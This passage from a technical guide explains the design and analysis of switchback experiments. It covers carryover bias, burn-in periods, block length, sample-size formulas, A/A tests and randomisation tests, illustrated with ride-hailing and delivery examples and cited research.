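Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The two stay in balance when l grows in proportion to T^(1/3), and both then shrink as T^(−2/3). The typical error is the square root of their sum, so it shrinks as T^(−1/3). Hu and Wager prove that no choice of block length and burn-in can guarantee a faster rate when a firm uses the ordinary comparison of averages to estimate the average effect over the whole test. Without carryover, the error would shrink as T^(−1/2). To halve its error, a firm therefore has to run the test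 eight times as long if effects carry over, compared with four times as long if they don't.

With a burn-in of b periods, the bias shrinks by a further factor of exp(−b/t_mix). Hu and Wager set b = (t_mix/2) × log T, which makes that factor 1/√T, and make each block only a little longer than the burn-in. The error then shrinks as √(log T / T), which is nearly the rate without carryover. With a mixing time of 30 minutes and two weeks of minute-by-minute data, the formula gives a burn-in of about two and a half hours. They don't recommend applying the formula mechanically, because the mixing time is hard to estimate and the constants matter in a test of realistic length. They suggest trying different values in simulations based on the firm's own data, and say a burn-in of half the block may be reasonable.

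Burn-in gives a faster rate, but the firm then estimates the average effect over only the periods it keeps instead of every period of the test. If the effect can vary over time by as much as Ψ, the two averages can differ by up to Ψ × b/l.

Whether this matters depends on which periods the firm drops. Suppose a delivery company starts two-hour blocks at midnight and drops the first hour of each. It never uses data from 6 to 7 in the evening, when a busy-time fee may have its largest effect. Hu and Wager give an example that avoids this problem. Their test runs for two weeks, with blocks of 192 minutes and a burn-in of 96. A week contains 52.5 blocks, so the second week's blocks start half a block out of step with the first week's, and each minute of the week is dropped in one week and kept in the other. The two targets are then about equally useful for deciding whether to adopt the policy.

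A firm that still wants the average over every period can use their bias-corrected estimator. When two successive coin flips agree, the policy doesn't change at the start of the second block, and there is no fresh carryover to wait out. The estimator therefore keeps the burn-in data from those blocks. Since this happens only half the time, it gives the data about double weight, so that every part of the block counts equally on average. As a formula,

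estimate = ((l − b)/l) × D_late + (b/l) × D_early.

D_late is the ordinary difference in averages after the burn-in. D_early is the difference in averages during the burn-in, using only blocks that follow a block with the same policy. In the example with a 30-minute time constant and two-hour blocks, this raises the measured share of the true effect from 94% to 97%, if the effect is constant over time. It also raises the variance somewhat, because D_early uses half as many blocks.

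Hu and Wager tested all three methods in a small simulated system with slow mixing, using 20,000 periods and blocks of 200. The ordinary comparison's 95% confidence intervals contained the quantity they were meant to estimate in 0% of 1,000 runs, compared with about 94% with a burn-in and about 93% with the bias-corrected estimator. Burn-ins of 50, 100 and 150 periods gave similar results. A longer test makes the ordinary comparison's intervals less reliable, because they narrow around a biased estimate until they always exclude the true value.

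The damage was smaller in their ride-hailing simulator. The test compared two rules for offering shared rides in 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds each and measured the company's profit.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error | Intervals containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burn-in | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 | 78% |
| Burn-in of 800 seconds | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 | 92% |
| Burn-in of 1,600 seconds | 0.09 | 2.88 | 8.24 | 90% |
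| Bias-corrected, 800 seconds | 0.40 | 2.75 | 7.66 | 92% |
| Bias-corrected, 1,600 seconds | 0.09 | 3.09 | 9.47 | 92% |

Dropping the first fifth of each block removed most of the bias and barely increased the standard error. Dropping the first two fifths removed nearly all the remaining bias, but the extra noise outweighed the gain. The coverage figures come from only 100 runs, so the differences between 90% and 92% could easily be due to chance.

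### Can carryover make an effect look too large?

In the exponential example, carryover always makes the ordinary comparison of averages understate the total effect, because the averages include time when the effect is still building up. *Conservative Inference in Switchback Experiments* (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of any system in which a higher starting state tends to lead to a higher state later and the outcome always rises with the state. For instance, a city with more drivers now will tend to have more drivers in half an hour, and completed trips will rise with the number of drivers.

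They also find that the usual methods overstate the variance, so the firm's intervals are too wide as well as centred too close to zero. Both errors make the firm less likely to declare an effect. If this were true everywhere, a firm that found a significant result could ignore carryover, because the policy would work at least as well as the test suggested. The firm would still underestimate the effect and sometimes drop a policy that worked.

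As the previous section described, 68% of Xiong and colleagues' 890 estimated ride-hailing curves changed sign as the policy stayed on for longer. Most also rose and fell at different points instead of moving steadily in one direction. Even allowing for noise, this suggests that the effects of many policies on that platform don't simply build up to their full size.

The findings are consistent because the proof holds only under its conditions. If a surge price first deters riders and later wins them back by attracting more drivers, its short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, so it doesn't meet the condition that everything moves together. Blanchet and colleagues also checked their result in a ride-hailing simulation calibrated to real data, so ride-hailing as a whole is not an exception. Whether the result applies depends on the policy and on the outcome that the firm measures.

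The table uses invented policies to show how much this matters. Each row is a policy with an immediate effect on ride requests and a delayed effect that builds up with a time constant of 30 minutes. The last three columns apply the measured shares of 37%, 75% and 94% to the delayed effect.

| Immediate effect | Delayed effect at full size | True total effect | 30-minute blocks | Two-hour blocks | Two-hour blocks, first hour dropped |
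|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +2% | +2% | +0.7% | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| −4% | +6% | +2% | −1.8% | +0.5% | +1.6% |
| −5% | +3% | −2% | −3.9% | −2.7% | −2.2% |

The result for the first policy matches the proof. For the second, 30-minute blocks give an estimate with the wrong sign, so the firm would reject a policy that increases requests. For the third, they make the harm look nearly twice as large as it is. A firm therefore can't treat its estimate as a cautious lower bound unless it has reason to think that the immediate and delayed effects have the same sign. Longer blocks and a burn-in bring the estimate closer to the truth in all three rows, whatever the direction of the error.

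### Correlated noise favours short blocks

Short blocks give more comparisons. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2025) adds that their value also depends on how noise in one period relates to noise in the next. Traffic that is unusually heavy at 5:00 is usually still heavy at 5:30. Statisticians call this positive autocorrelation, and the paper found it in drivers' income in two datasets from a ride-hailing company.

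Suppose a policy has no carryover and the noise in two successive half hours is e₁ and e₂, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. If the firm uses the same policy in both half hours, the total noise is e₁ + e₂, which has a variance of 3. If it switches policies between them and compares the results, the noise in the comparison is e₁ − e₂, which has a variance of 1. The variance is lower because conditions that last through both half hours, such as heavy traffic, affect both policies and largely cancel out.

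The advantage of fast switching grows quickly when the correlation is strong. Suppose neighbouring half hours have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further half hour. The noise that a day of 48 half hours adds to the comparison then has a relative variance of 733 if one policy runs all day, 48 if the firm alternates every three hours, and 3 if it alternates every half hour, so the standard errors are in a ratio of about 16 to 4 to 1. A firm should expect a smaller gain in practice, because real data also contain noise that doesn't persist from one half hour to the next, and fast switching doesn't reduce that noise.

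The paper proves a general version for designs that alternate within each day and swap the starting policy from one day to the next, and compares these designs with alternating whole days. Switching within the day is more precise when carryover is weak and the noise is positively correlated. The designs perform equally well in large samples when the noise is uncorrelated. Alternating whole days is better when most of the correlations are negative or when carryover is strong.

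The researchers checked this in simulations built on 40 days of data from each of two cities, when the company used a single dispatch policy. They added artificial effects of different sizes, with carryover that grew along with the immediate effect. Frequent switching gave the smallest error when the added effect was zero or 2%, while alternating days gave the smallest error when it was 15%. Ride-hailing firms mostly look for effects at the small end of that range, which favours frequent switching.

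The paper recommends that a firm choose time intervals long enough that it can predict the market's next state from only the current state and the current policy. If carryover is strong, the firm should alternate policies by day. If carryover is weak, it should switch policies at every interval when the noise is positively correlated, and alternate by day otherwise.

This advice assumes an analysis like the researchers', which uses methods from reinforcement learning. Instead of dropping the first part of each block, these methods estimate how each policy changes the state of the market and how that state changes later outcomes, then calculate what would happen if one policy ran all day. In the two cities, the state consisted of the number of ride requests and the drivers' total time online. If a dispatch rule mainly changes where the drivers are, those two numbers may miss much of its carryover,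 and switching every half hour would bring back the bias the methods are supposed to remove. The methods also treat each day as independent of the others, which is plausible for a ride-hailing market that empties between 1 and 5 in the morning but not for outcomes such as habits, which persist overnight.

### Learning the length from earlier experiments

A firm can also use the effect curves to choose the length of each period. Xiong and colleagues asked which design would have worked best for the kinds of effect their platform had seen before. They first smoothed the 56 minute-by-minute values in each curve, assuming that the effect had levelled off by the end.

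They then used the curves to run synthetic experiments. In each one, they drew two weeks of real data from a market, drew one of the curves at random, and added the effect that the curve implied under a given design. Because they had added the effect themselves, they could measure the error of each design's estimate. They did this 500 times for six types of design, each with average block lengths of 28, 56 and 112 minutes.

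The best design used blocks of random length averaging 112 minutes and reversed the first week's assignments in the second week. Its mean squared error was 33% lower than that of the platform's existing design, which used fixed blocks of 56 minutes. Balancing the two weeks in this way mattered most, followed by the average block length. Randomising the exact switching times had a mild effect.

The best block length depended on whether the design balanced the weeks. Without balancing, noise was the main source of error, and faster switching reduced it. Once balancing had removed much of the noise, bias from carryover became the larger problem, and longer blocks did better. This helps explain why the platform's data favoured longer blocks while the work on autocorrelation favoured short ones. Xiong and colleagues used a simple weighted comparison that doesn't correct for carryover, so their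 design had to limit the bias. A firm can switch faster if it trusts a model to remove that bias.

Their theory gives a rule of thumb for that bias. If demand is even over time and carryover comes equally from each of the last h minutes, fixed blocks of length l ≥ h miss a share h/(2l) of the carryover effect. With 40 minutes of carryover, 56-minute blocks miss 36% and 112-minute blocks miss 18%.

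Random switching times also reduce interference between experiments that the firm runs at the same time. If two teams both use 56-minute blocks that start together, one team's policy may happen to coincide with the other's for much of the test. In the synthetic experiments, running a second experiment at the same time generally increased the error, most clearly when both used 56-minute blocks. In that setting, 56-minute blocks could even do worse than 28-minute ones. Besides random lengths, Xiong and colleagues suggest giving the experiments different block lengths or starting them at different times.

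The 33% comes from synthetic experiments on one platform, and the curves behind it can't show an effect that takes several hours to appear. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 112-minute curves, the same design came out best, which gives some reassurance about effects of up to about two hours.

The approach also needs many earlier experiments. The owners of an AI-run firm would have none when they gave their first temporary order, so they would have to guess how long the firm takes to change course. They would do better to begin with long blocks, because guessing too low produces a bias that more data won't remove, while guessing too high mainly makes the estimate less precise.

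## Working out how many switches are needed

Longer blocks reduce the bias from carryover, but fewer of them fit into a test. The smallest effect a switchback can detect depends largely on the number of independently assigned blocks, and much less on the number of transactions. In Liu and Zhong's example of the two fares, 20,000 ride requests fall into 20 blocks, so the firm makes only 20 random assignments. A concert that clogs the streets during one block affects all 1,000 requests in that block, and all of them have the same fare.

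The design effect measures how much information the firm loses because transactions in the same block are correlated. It equals 1 + ρ × (k − 1), where k is the number of transactions in each block and ρ is the correlation between two transactions in the same block. With 20 blocks of 1,000 requests and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the 20,000 requests carry as much information as about 198 independent ones. Recording ten times as many requests in the same 20 blocks would raise that number only to about 200, while doubling the number of blocks would raise it to about 396.

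A firm that ignores the design effect will see effects that don't exist. Sneider (2019), in *Experiment Rigor for Switchback Experiment Analysis*, took a few weeks of DoorDash deliveries and repeatedly split the blocks at random into two groups, without changing anything else. A standard test at the 5% level should find a difference between such groups in about 5% of cases, but a test that assumed each delivery was independent found one in 62%.

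### The sample-size formula

Suppose a firm wants to know how many blocks it needs under each policy. If n is that number and σ is the standard deviation of the block averages, the difference between the two policies' averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). At the 5% level, the firm declares an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

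n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

A firm might assign each city a policy every day and want to detect a 1% change in a metric that has a standard deviation of 5% across city-days. It would need 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 392, independent city-days per policy. Two policies would need 784 in total, which would take 98 days in eight cities.

The effect is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the length of the test. The table keeps the standard deviation at 5%.

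| Effect to detect | City-days per policy | Days in eight cities | Days in one city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,568 | 392 | 3,136 |
| 1% | 392 | 98 | 784 |
| 2% | 98 | 25 | 196 |
| 5% | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Ride-hailing firms typically look for gains of 0.5% to 2%, which fall in the top three rows. With daily blocks in eight cities, a firm would need from 25 days to more than a year to detect them.

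Ride-hailing firms usually shorten the wait by using blocks of an hour or half an hour. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Two-Armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* that a test of a few weeks still yields only a few hundred observations. Two weeks of hourly blocks in one city give 336. If hourly averages also had a standard deviation of 5%, the smallest effect the firm could reliably detect would be about 1.5%. But hourly averages usually vary more than daily ones, and a standard deviation of 10% would raise the figure to 3.1%, which is larger than typical dispatch gains. Running the test for the same two weeks in 100 regions of similar size, each with its own coin flips, would lower that 3.1% to 0.3%.

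### Correlation between days

Busy days tend to follow busy days, but the firm still needs 98 days if it flips a new coin for each city every day. Two neighbouring days are then as likely to have opposite policies as the same one, and Pankratev shows that the correlation therefore cancels out on average.

The correlation does raise the requirement if the firm keeps each policy in place for several days, as slow carryover may force it to do. Suppose the correlation between two days is ρ when they are neighbours, ρ² when they are two days apart, and so on. Liu and Zhong give the variance of an average over k successive days as

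(σ²/k²) × [ k + 2 × Σ (k − h) × ρʰ ],

where the sum runs over h from 1 to k − 1. For a two-day block with ρ = 0.5, this is 0.75σ². Two independent days would have given 0.5σ², so the firm needs 50% more city-days. The table applies the formula to the 1% effect in eight cities.

| Firm redraws the policy | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 98 days | 98 days | 98 days | 98 days |
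| Every two days | 98 days | 118 days | 147 days | 176 days |
| Every week | 98 days | 138 days | 238 days | 439 days |

Correlation between cities also lengthens the test if they all share one coin flip. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two of the eight cities on the same day, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 7, or 3.1, and the daily test would take 304 days. Flipping a separate coin for each city avoids this.

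### The fewest blocks that can show an effect

When the effect is very large, the formula gives a very small number of blocks. Suppose the owners of an AI-run firm order it to drop a fee that it charges on nearly every sale. If the firm complies, the share of sales with the fee falls by almost 100 percentage points. If that share normally varies by five points from block to block, the formula gives less than one block per policy. A few blocks can't rule out coincidence, though, and the owners can work out how many they need by simple counting.

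If the policy makes no difference, the outcomes would have been the same whichever sequence of policies the coin flips had produced. A randomisation test therefore recalculates the difference between the policies for every sequence that could have come up. The p-value is the proportion of sequences that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. The real sequence always counts towards that proportion, so the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of possible sequences.

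If a fair coin flip assigns each block, four blocks have 16 possible sequences, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.063. Five blocks have 32 possible sequences, which lowers the smallest p-value to 1/32, or 0.031, so a result below 0.05 needs at least five blocks. A t-test could give a smaller p-value from four blocks, but only by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, and four blocks are far too few to check that assumption.

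Five fair coin flips also have a 1 in 16 chance of all landing the same way, which would leave the firm with nothing to compare. The firm can prevent this by choosing exactly half the blocks at random, in advance, to have the new policy. This allows fewer sequences than coin flips do, with 20 for six blocks and 70 for eight.

| Blocks | Sequences with fair coins | Smallest p-value | Sequences with half the blocks on | Smallest p-value |
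|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | – | – |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 70 | 0.014 |

These p-values are for a one-sided test, in which the firm predicts the direction of the change beforehand. A two-sided test doubles them, because swapping "on" and "off" throughout a sequence gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction. The test then needs six blocks if each is assigned by a fair coin flip. If exactly half the blocks must be on, six are no longer enough, but eight still are, with a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

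Only blocks that the firm can use count towards the total, and carryover can leave very few. Liu and Zhong describe a simulated test with 300,000 ride requests in 300 blocks of 1,000. Their analysis assumes that carryover lasts for 5,000 requests, so a stretch of requests contains clean data only if the policy stays the same for at least six blocks in a row. The test divides the blocks beforehand into 50 groups of six. A coin flip sets each block's policy, so all six blocks in a group have the same policy with a probability of 1/32, and on average only 1.56 groups are usable. The chance of getting fewer than the necessary five is 98%. If the firm had divided the same requests into 30 blocks of 10,000, the second half of every block would have been clean, giving 30 usable comparisons.

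### Measuring the noise with A/A tests

The sample-size formula needs the standard deviation of the block averages, which a firm can measure with an A/A test. In an A/A test, the firm randomises blocks as usual but applies the same policy to both groups, so any difference between them is noise.

Kastelman and Ramesh describe how DoorDash used a series of long A/A tests in 2018 to choose its units. The team switched between two identical policies at different speeds and compared the margins of error, then did much the same with regions of different sizes. Shorter blocks gave more units, but each unit's average varied more because it covered fewer deliveries.

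Halving the block length doubles the number of blocks, which divides the margin of error by √2, or about 1.41, if the standard deviation of the block averages stays the same. Halving the length therefore improves precision as long as that standard deviation rises by less than 41%. Suppose two-hour averages have a standard deviation of 9% and half-hour averages 12%. Two weeks in one city contain 168 two-hour blocks or 672 half-hour blocks. The standard error of the difference between the policies is 1.4% with two-hour blocks and 0.9% with half-hour blocks.

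An A/A test cannot detect bias from carryover, because both groups get the same policy and there is no difference to carry over. DoorDash had to weigh the margins of error against that risk separately, and chose 30-minute windows and regions roughly the size of a city. If the team noticed bias in a real experiment, it stopped the test and restarted it with longer windows or larger regions.

DoorDash later ran A/A tests by simulation, which uses no live traffic. Sneider's random splits of past deliveries were tests of this kind, and they let the company compare methods of analysis as well as block lengths. A multilevel model, which separates variation between blocks from variation within them, gave false positives in 3% of the simulations. When Sneider added a known effect to the data, the model detected it 93% of the time. It also reached a significant result in about 30% less time than a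 comparison of block averages.

According to Feng and Bauman, by 2022 the courier team was basing its power calculations on the number of clusters, such as region-time blocks, rather than the number of deliveries. It usually rounded test lengths to whole weeks so that each day of the week counted equally.

A firm can use Pankratev's formula to do the calculation without simulations. In ordinary conditions, the formula's predictions of the variance were off by about 2% to 7% on average. With ten or fewer region-time blocks, or with regions of very unequal size, it overstated the variance by 15% or more, so a firm that relied on it would run its test longer than necessary.

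### Balancing by hour and weekday

Much of the variation between blocks is predictable. In the ride-hailing data that Xiong and colleagues studied, far more riders opened the app at 6 p.m. than at 3 a.m., and the evening peaks were higher from Friday to Sunday. The share of riders who requested a trip also varied over the day. If the firm assigns a policy to each block by an independent coin flip, the new policy may get both Friday evenings of a two-week test, and the firm may mistake the Friday peak for an effect of the policy.

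The platform drew the first week's assignments at random and reversed them in the second. If the new policy ran from 6:00 to 6:56 on the first Friday, the old one ran at that time on the second. Each hour of the week then appeared once under each policy, so any pattern that repeated weekly cancelled out.

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 5%, so the variance is 25, and differences between weekdays account for 16 of that. Balancing the weekdays leaves 9, which reduces the number of city-days per policy needed to detect a 1% effect from 392 to 141. In eight cities, the test then takes 35 days instead of 98, or six weeks once the firm rounds it up to complete pairs of weeks.

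In the synthetic experiments described in the previous section, balancing reduced the error more than any other change. The 33% improvement reported there doesn't include this gain, because the platform's existing design was already balanced.

Balancing also makes the schedule less random, because the firm flips coins only for the first week. A balanced two-week test with daily blocks in one city has seven flips and 128 possible sequences, compared with 16,384 if the firm drew all 14 days independently. Having 128 sequences is still enough for a p-value below 0.05, but anyone who knows the first week's schedule can work out the second's. The agents in an AI-run firm might try this, though ride-hailing passengers are unlikely to.

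Balancing leaves some noise, such as the effect of a storm over one city. A firm can reduce this noise by predicting each block's outcome from information that the policy cannot affect, then analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The predictions should focus on conditions that a whole block shares. In Pankratev's typical marketplace, halving the variance from shared shocks cuts the total variance of 0.70 by 0.325, while halving the variance from individual orders cuts it by only 0.02.

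*Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) tested such adjustments in simulations with 200 regions and 24 hourly periods. Without adjustment, the test detected the simulated effect 13% of the time. One method based on machine-learning predictions raised this to 37% and another to 45%, with no extra switches. By the sample-size formula, reaching 45% without adjustment would take about five times as much data. The simulations assumed no carryover, so the gain in a real market may be smaller.

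### When the firm must also estimate the carryover

All these calculations assume that the firm knows how long carryover lasts. Bojinov and colleagues propose a way to test a guess when it doesn't. The firm runs one switchback designed for a shorter carryover length and another for a longer one, either in two comparable cities or in the same city at two well-separated times. If carryover lasts no longer than the shorter length, both runs estimate the same effect. A clear difference between the two estimates means that carryover lasts longer than the shorter length.

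They advise making each run more than 100 times as long as the carryover, but even that may not be enough. In their simulated example, carryover lasted two periods, and they tested whether allowing for one was sufficient. It was not, but the p-value was 0.18 with runs of 210 periods and 0.16 with runs of 1,020. It fell below 0.05 only with runs of 2,010 periods, about 1,000 times the carryover. Each p-value comes from a single simulated test, so chance affected the results.

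| Carryover lasts | One run of 100 carryover lengths | Two such runs in the same city | One run of 1,000 carryover lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 8 days | 17 days | 83 days |
| Two days | 200 days | 400 days | 5.5 years |

A ride-hailing firm with two hours of carryover could check its guess at the carryover length in under three weeks, but a firm with two days of carryover would need more than a year. Even then, a result showing no clear difference might only mean that the runs were too short. That firm would do better to assume a generous carryover length from the start and accept a less precise estimate of the policy's effect.

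## Analysing the results and checking the assumptions

When a switchback ends, the firm has data on many transactions but far fewer blocks. Since it randomised the blocks, it should compare their averages. It then needs a standard error or a randomisation test to judge whether chance could explain any difference, and some evidence that carryover and anticipation haven't distorted the difference.

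### Averaging the blocks

Kastelman and Ramesh describe how DoorDash analysed its switchback experiments in 2018. The team averaged the deliveries within each region-time block, then took a simple average of the blocks under each policy, so a block with five deliveries counted as much as one with 500. Weighting each block by its number of deliveries instead gives the same figure as averaging all the deliveries. The two results usually converge over time. If they don't, the policy affects busy blocks differently from quiet ones.

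| Block | Policy | Deliveries | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 a.m. | old | 10 | 40 |
| Tuesday, 1 a.m. | new | 10 | 30 |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | new | 90 | 44 |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | old | 90 | 40 |

In this invented example, the simple averages are 37 minutes under the new policy and 40 under the old, so the new policy looks three minutes faster. The weighted averages are 42.6 and 40, so it looks 2.6 minutes slower. Sneider warns that the two methods can also give opposite results at DoorDash. The simple average measures the effect on a typical block, and the weighted average measures the effect on a typical delivery. A firm that cares about its customers' waiting times usually wants the weighted figure, but it should report both.

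The choice also affects precision. In Pankratev's typical marketplace, the weighted comparison has a relative variance of 0.70, because a few very large blocks dominate it, while the simple comparison has a relative variance of 0.33. The simple comparison does worse when many blocks contain only one or two orders, since it gives their noisy averages as much weight as any other block's. But Pankratev's model assumes that the policy has the same effect in every block. If the effect varies with how busy a block is, as in the table, the two comparisons estimate different quantities, so the one with the lower variance can't simply replace the other.

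### Standard errors for correlated blocks

Delivery times in one block tend to resemble those in the next, so the blocks aren't independent pieces of information. A sandwich estimator, also called a robust standard error, allows for this. Write e for the gap between a block's average and the overall average for its policy. Give each block a weight a, equal to 1/n for the new policy and −1/n for the old, where n is the number of blocks under each. The variance of the difference between the policies is then

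- if all blocks are independent: Σ a²e², summed over blocks
- if blocks in the same region may be correlated: Σ (Σ ae)², where the inner sum runs over the blocks in a region and the outer sum over regions.

Suppose two blocks in one region both run two minutes slow. Under the independent formula, they contribute 8/n². Under the regional formula, they contribute 16/n² if they had the same policy, because their errors add, and zero if they had different policies, because their errors cancel. When the firm flips a fair coin for each block, the two cases are equally likely, so the regional formula also gives 8/n² on average.

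This helps explain DoorDash's results. Kastelman and Ramesh found that the sandwich estimator changed the variance by less than 10% in the company's A/A tests. Ignoring the correlation between deliveries in the same block had a much larger effect, producing the 62% false positive rate that Sneider found. Deliveries in the same block always have the same policy, so their shared errors never cancel.

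Robust standard errors are unreliable when there are few regions. In the simulations in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time with ten or fewer regions. Robust standard errors also don't measure bias. When the paper simulated carryover strong enough to reverse the sign of the estimate, the unadjusted analysis found a significant effect in the wrong direction 11% of the time. The most precise method did so 38% of the time, because its narrower intervals more often lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

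### A randomisation test on six blocks

A randomisation test needs no formula for the standard error, so it is useful to a firm with few regions, or to the owners of a single AI-run firm. It works only if the firm knows exactly how it drew the schedule.

Suppose a delivery company divides an evening into six blocks and randomly picks blocks 3, 4 and 6 for a busy-time fee. The average delivery times in the six blocks are 47, 45, 39, 42, 41 and 40 minutes. Blocks with the fee average 40.3 minutes and the others 44.3, a difference of −4.0 minutes.

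To run the test, the company holds these six times fixed, redraws the schedule and recalculates the difference. The 20 possible schedules include these four:

| Blocks with the fee | Average with fee | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6 (the real draw) | 40.3 | 44.3 | −4.0 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 40.0 | 44.7 | −4.7 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 42.0 | 42.7 | −0.7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 44.7 | 40.0 | +4.7 |

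Of the 20 schedules, only the top two in the table give a fall of at least four minutes. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10 (0.20 for a two-sided test), so chance could plausibly explain the result.

The redraws have to follow the rule that produced the real schedule. If the company had flipped a coin for each block, the redraws would also have to include schedules with two or four fee blocks. Longer tests have too many possible schedules to list, so the company would draw perhaps 999 at random and count the real one as the thousandth. If 30 of the 999 gave a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 31/1,000.

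### Why carryover spoils the plain version

The plain test assumes that no schedule would have changed any of the six delivery times. With carryover, a firm usually wants to test only whether the total effect is zero, which can be true even if changing the fee affects delivery times.

Suppose deliveries take 42 minutes under either policy if it is permanent, but 46 minutes in the first block after any change, while couriers adjust. The real schedule changes policy at the start of blocks 3, 5 and 6. Deliveries therefore take 46 minutes in two of the three blocks with the fee and one of the three without it, so the fee appears to add 1.3 minutes. If the company had put the fee on blocks 1, 2 and 3 instead, the policy would have changed only at block 4, and deliveries in blocks 3, 5 and 6 would have taken 42 minutes. The company therefore can't hold the delivery times in those blocks fixed when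 it redraws the schedule.

The plain test is still an exact test of the claim that no schedule has any effect, and Bojinov and colleagues present it that way. But a rejection may mean only that switching is disruptive. In simulations by Liu and Zhong, the plain test could reject too often when the total effect was zero, particularly when the noise included extreme values. Zeng and colleagues limit their randomisation test to settings without carryover.

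### Reassigning whole sections

Liu and Zhong's conditional test reassigns only those stretches of time where a zero total effect would leave the outcomes unchanged. The firm follows these steps:

1. Before drawing the schedule, choose a carryover length of m periods and group adjacent blocks into sections longer than m.
2. After the test, keep only the sections that had one policy throughout.
3. Drop the first m periods of each section kept.
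4. Calculate the difference between the sections with the new policy and those with the old.
5. Reassign each kept section as a whole, leave the mixed sections as they were, and recalculate. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large.

In their example of the two ride fares, a period is one request, each block has 1,000 requests, and m is 200. Suppose the first six blocks have the fares low, low, high, high, low, high, and the firm groups them in pairs. It keeps the first two pairs and discards the third, which mixes the fares. After dropping the first 200 requests of each remaining pair, it has requests 201 to 2,000 at the low fare and 2,201 to 4,000 at the high fare.

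Each of these requests follows at least 200 others at the same fare. If every request would have the same outcome under a permanent low fare as under a permanent high fare, changing the fare for the whole section wouldn't change these outcomes, so the firm can hold them fixed when it reassigns the fares. Two sections allow only four possible fare assignments, so the p-value can't be less than 1/4.

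The full example has 20 blocks, or ten pairs. Each pair has a 50% chance of having the same fare in both blocks, so the firm keeps five pairs on average, the minimum for a p-value below 0.05. The chance of keeping fewer than five is 38%. But the firm needs to combine blocks only when carryover lasts at least as long as a block, and here it is shorter. If the firm treated each block as its own section, it would keep all 20 blocks and use 16,000 requests instead of an average of 9,000.

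The firm has to fix the sections in advance. An analyst who saw the fares low, high, high, low might draw a section around the two middle blocks to keep them. Had the coins landed differently, the analyst would have drawn other sections, so the reassignments would no longer match how the data were produced. The firm also has to reassign fares with the right odds. If each block had a 60% chance of the high fare, and both blocks in a section got the same fare, the chance that it was the high one is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

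Liu and Zhong tried the method in a simulated ride-hailing market with 300 vehicles and 300,000 requests. The table shows how often the test found a significant effect when the price per unit of distance stayed the same, rose by half or doubled.

| Blocks | Same price | Price up by half | Price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.1% | 72% | 98% |
| 120 | 5.9% | 54% | 84% |
| 60 | 5.1% | 30% | 72% |
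| 30 | 4.1% | 18% | 48% |

False positives stayed close to the intended 5%. The figures for the price rises each come from only 50 simulated experiments, so they could be off by several percentage points, but they show how much power the test loses when there are few blocks.

The test can also reject when the average effect is zero. A policy that speeds up lunch deliveries and slows down dinner deliveries by the same amount has no average effect, but it does affect individual periods. To test the average alone, Liu and Zhong divide the difference by its standard error and recalculate both in every redraw. This version is exact only in the limit of many blocks.

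### Do effects last longer than assumed?

The conditional test is valid only if carryover ends within m periods. Liu and Zhong check this with data from the same run, whereas Bojinov and colleagues' method needs two runs. Liu and Zhong take the sections two at a time and drop the first m periods of the later one. They then compare the remaining outcomes in the later sections by the policy used in the last block of the section before. In the fare example, the check is whether the outcomes of requests 2,201 to 4,000 depend on the fare for requests 1,001 to 2,000. They shouldn't if carryover lasts no more than 200 requests. To calculate the p-value, Liu and Zhong redraw only the policy in that earlier block.

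A firm can test several carryover lengths, starting with the shortest and stopping at the first one that the data don't reject. Its chance of wrongly rejecting any length is then at most 5%. If it rejects 250 and 500 requests but not 1,000, it has evidence that carryover lasts longer than 500 requests, but not that it ends by 1,000, because the test may have missed longer carryover.

The check can miss a lot of carryover. In simulations that tested for carryover beyond two periods, it worked best when the extra carryover began in the third period, and less well when it began in the sixth. It can also miss carryover when positive and negative effects at different delays cancel out. The check also has only half as many comparisons as sections.

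The firm should look at the size of the difference the check finds, as well as its p-value. If effects simply add up over time and carryover fits within one block, this difference equals the part of the total effect that the main analysis misses. Suppose the main analysis finds that a fee cuts delivery times by eight minutes, and the check gives a difference of −0.5 minutes with a confidence interval from −3 to +2. The check is not significant, but the total effect could be anywhere from −11 to −6 minutes, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the main estimate.

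### Do outcomes respond to future policies?

Both procedures assume no anticipation. Liu and Zhong test this by keeping the real schedule up to a point chosen in advance and redrawing the rest. Up to that point, people face the same policies under both schedules, so without anticipation they would have behaved the same way.

The test compares the last outcome before the schedules differ with the average of all outcomes up to that point. If riders turn down a fare of $2.20 a mile because they know it is about to fall to $2, there will be unusually few completed trips just before the cheaper blocks. The firm calculates the share of redrawn schedules that fit this pattern at least as well as the real one. This share is not a valid p-value by itself, so Liu and Zhong double it.

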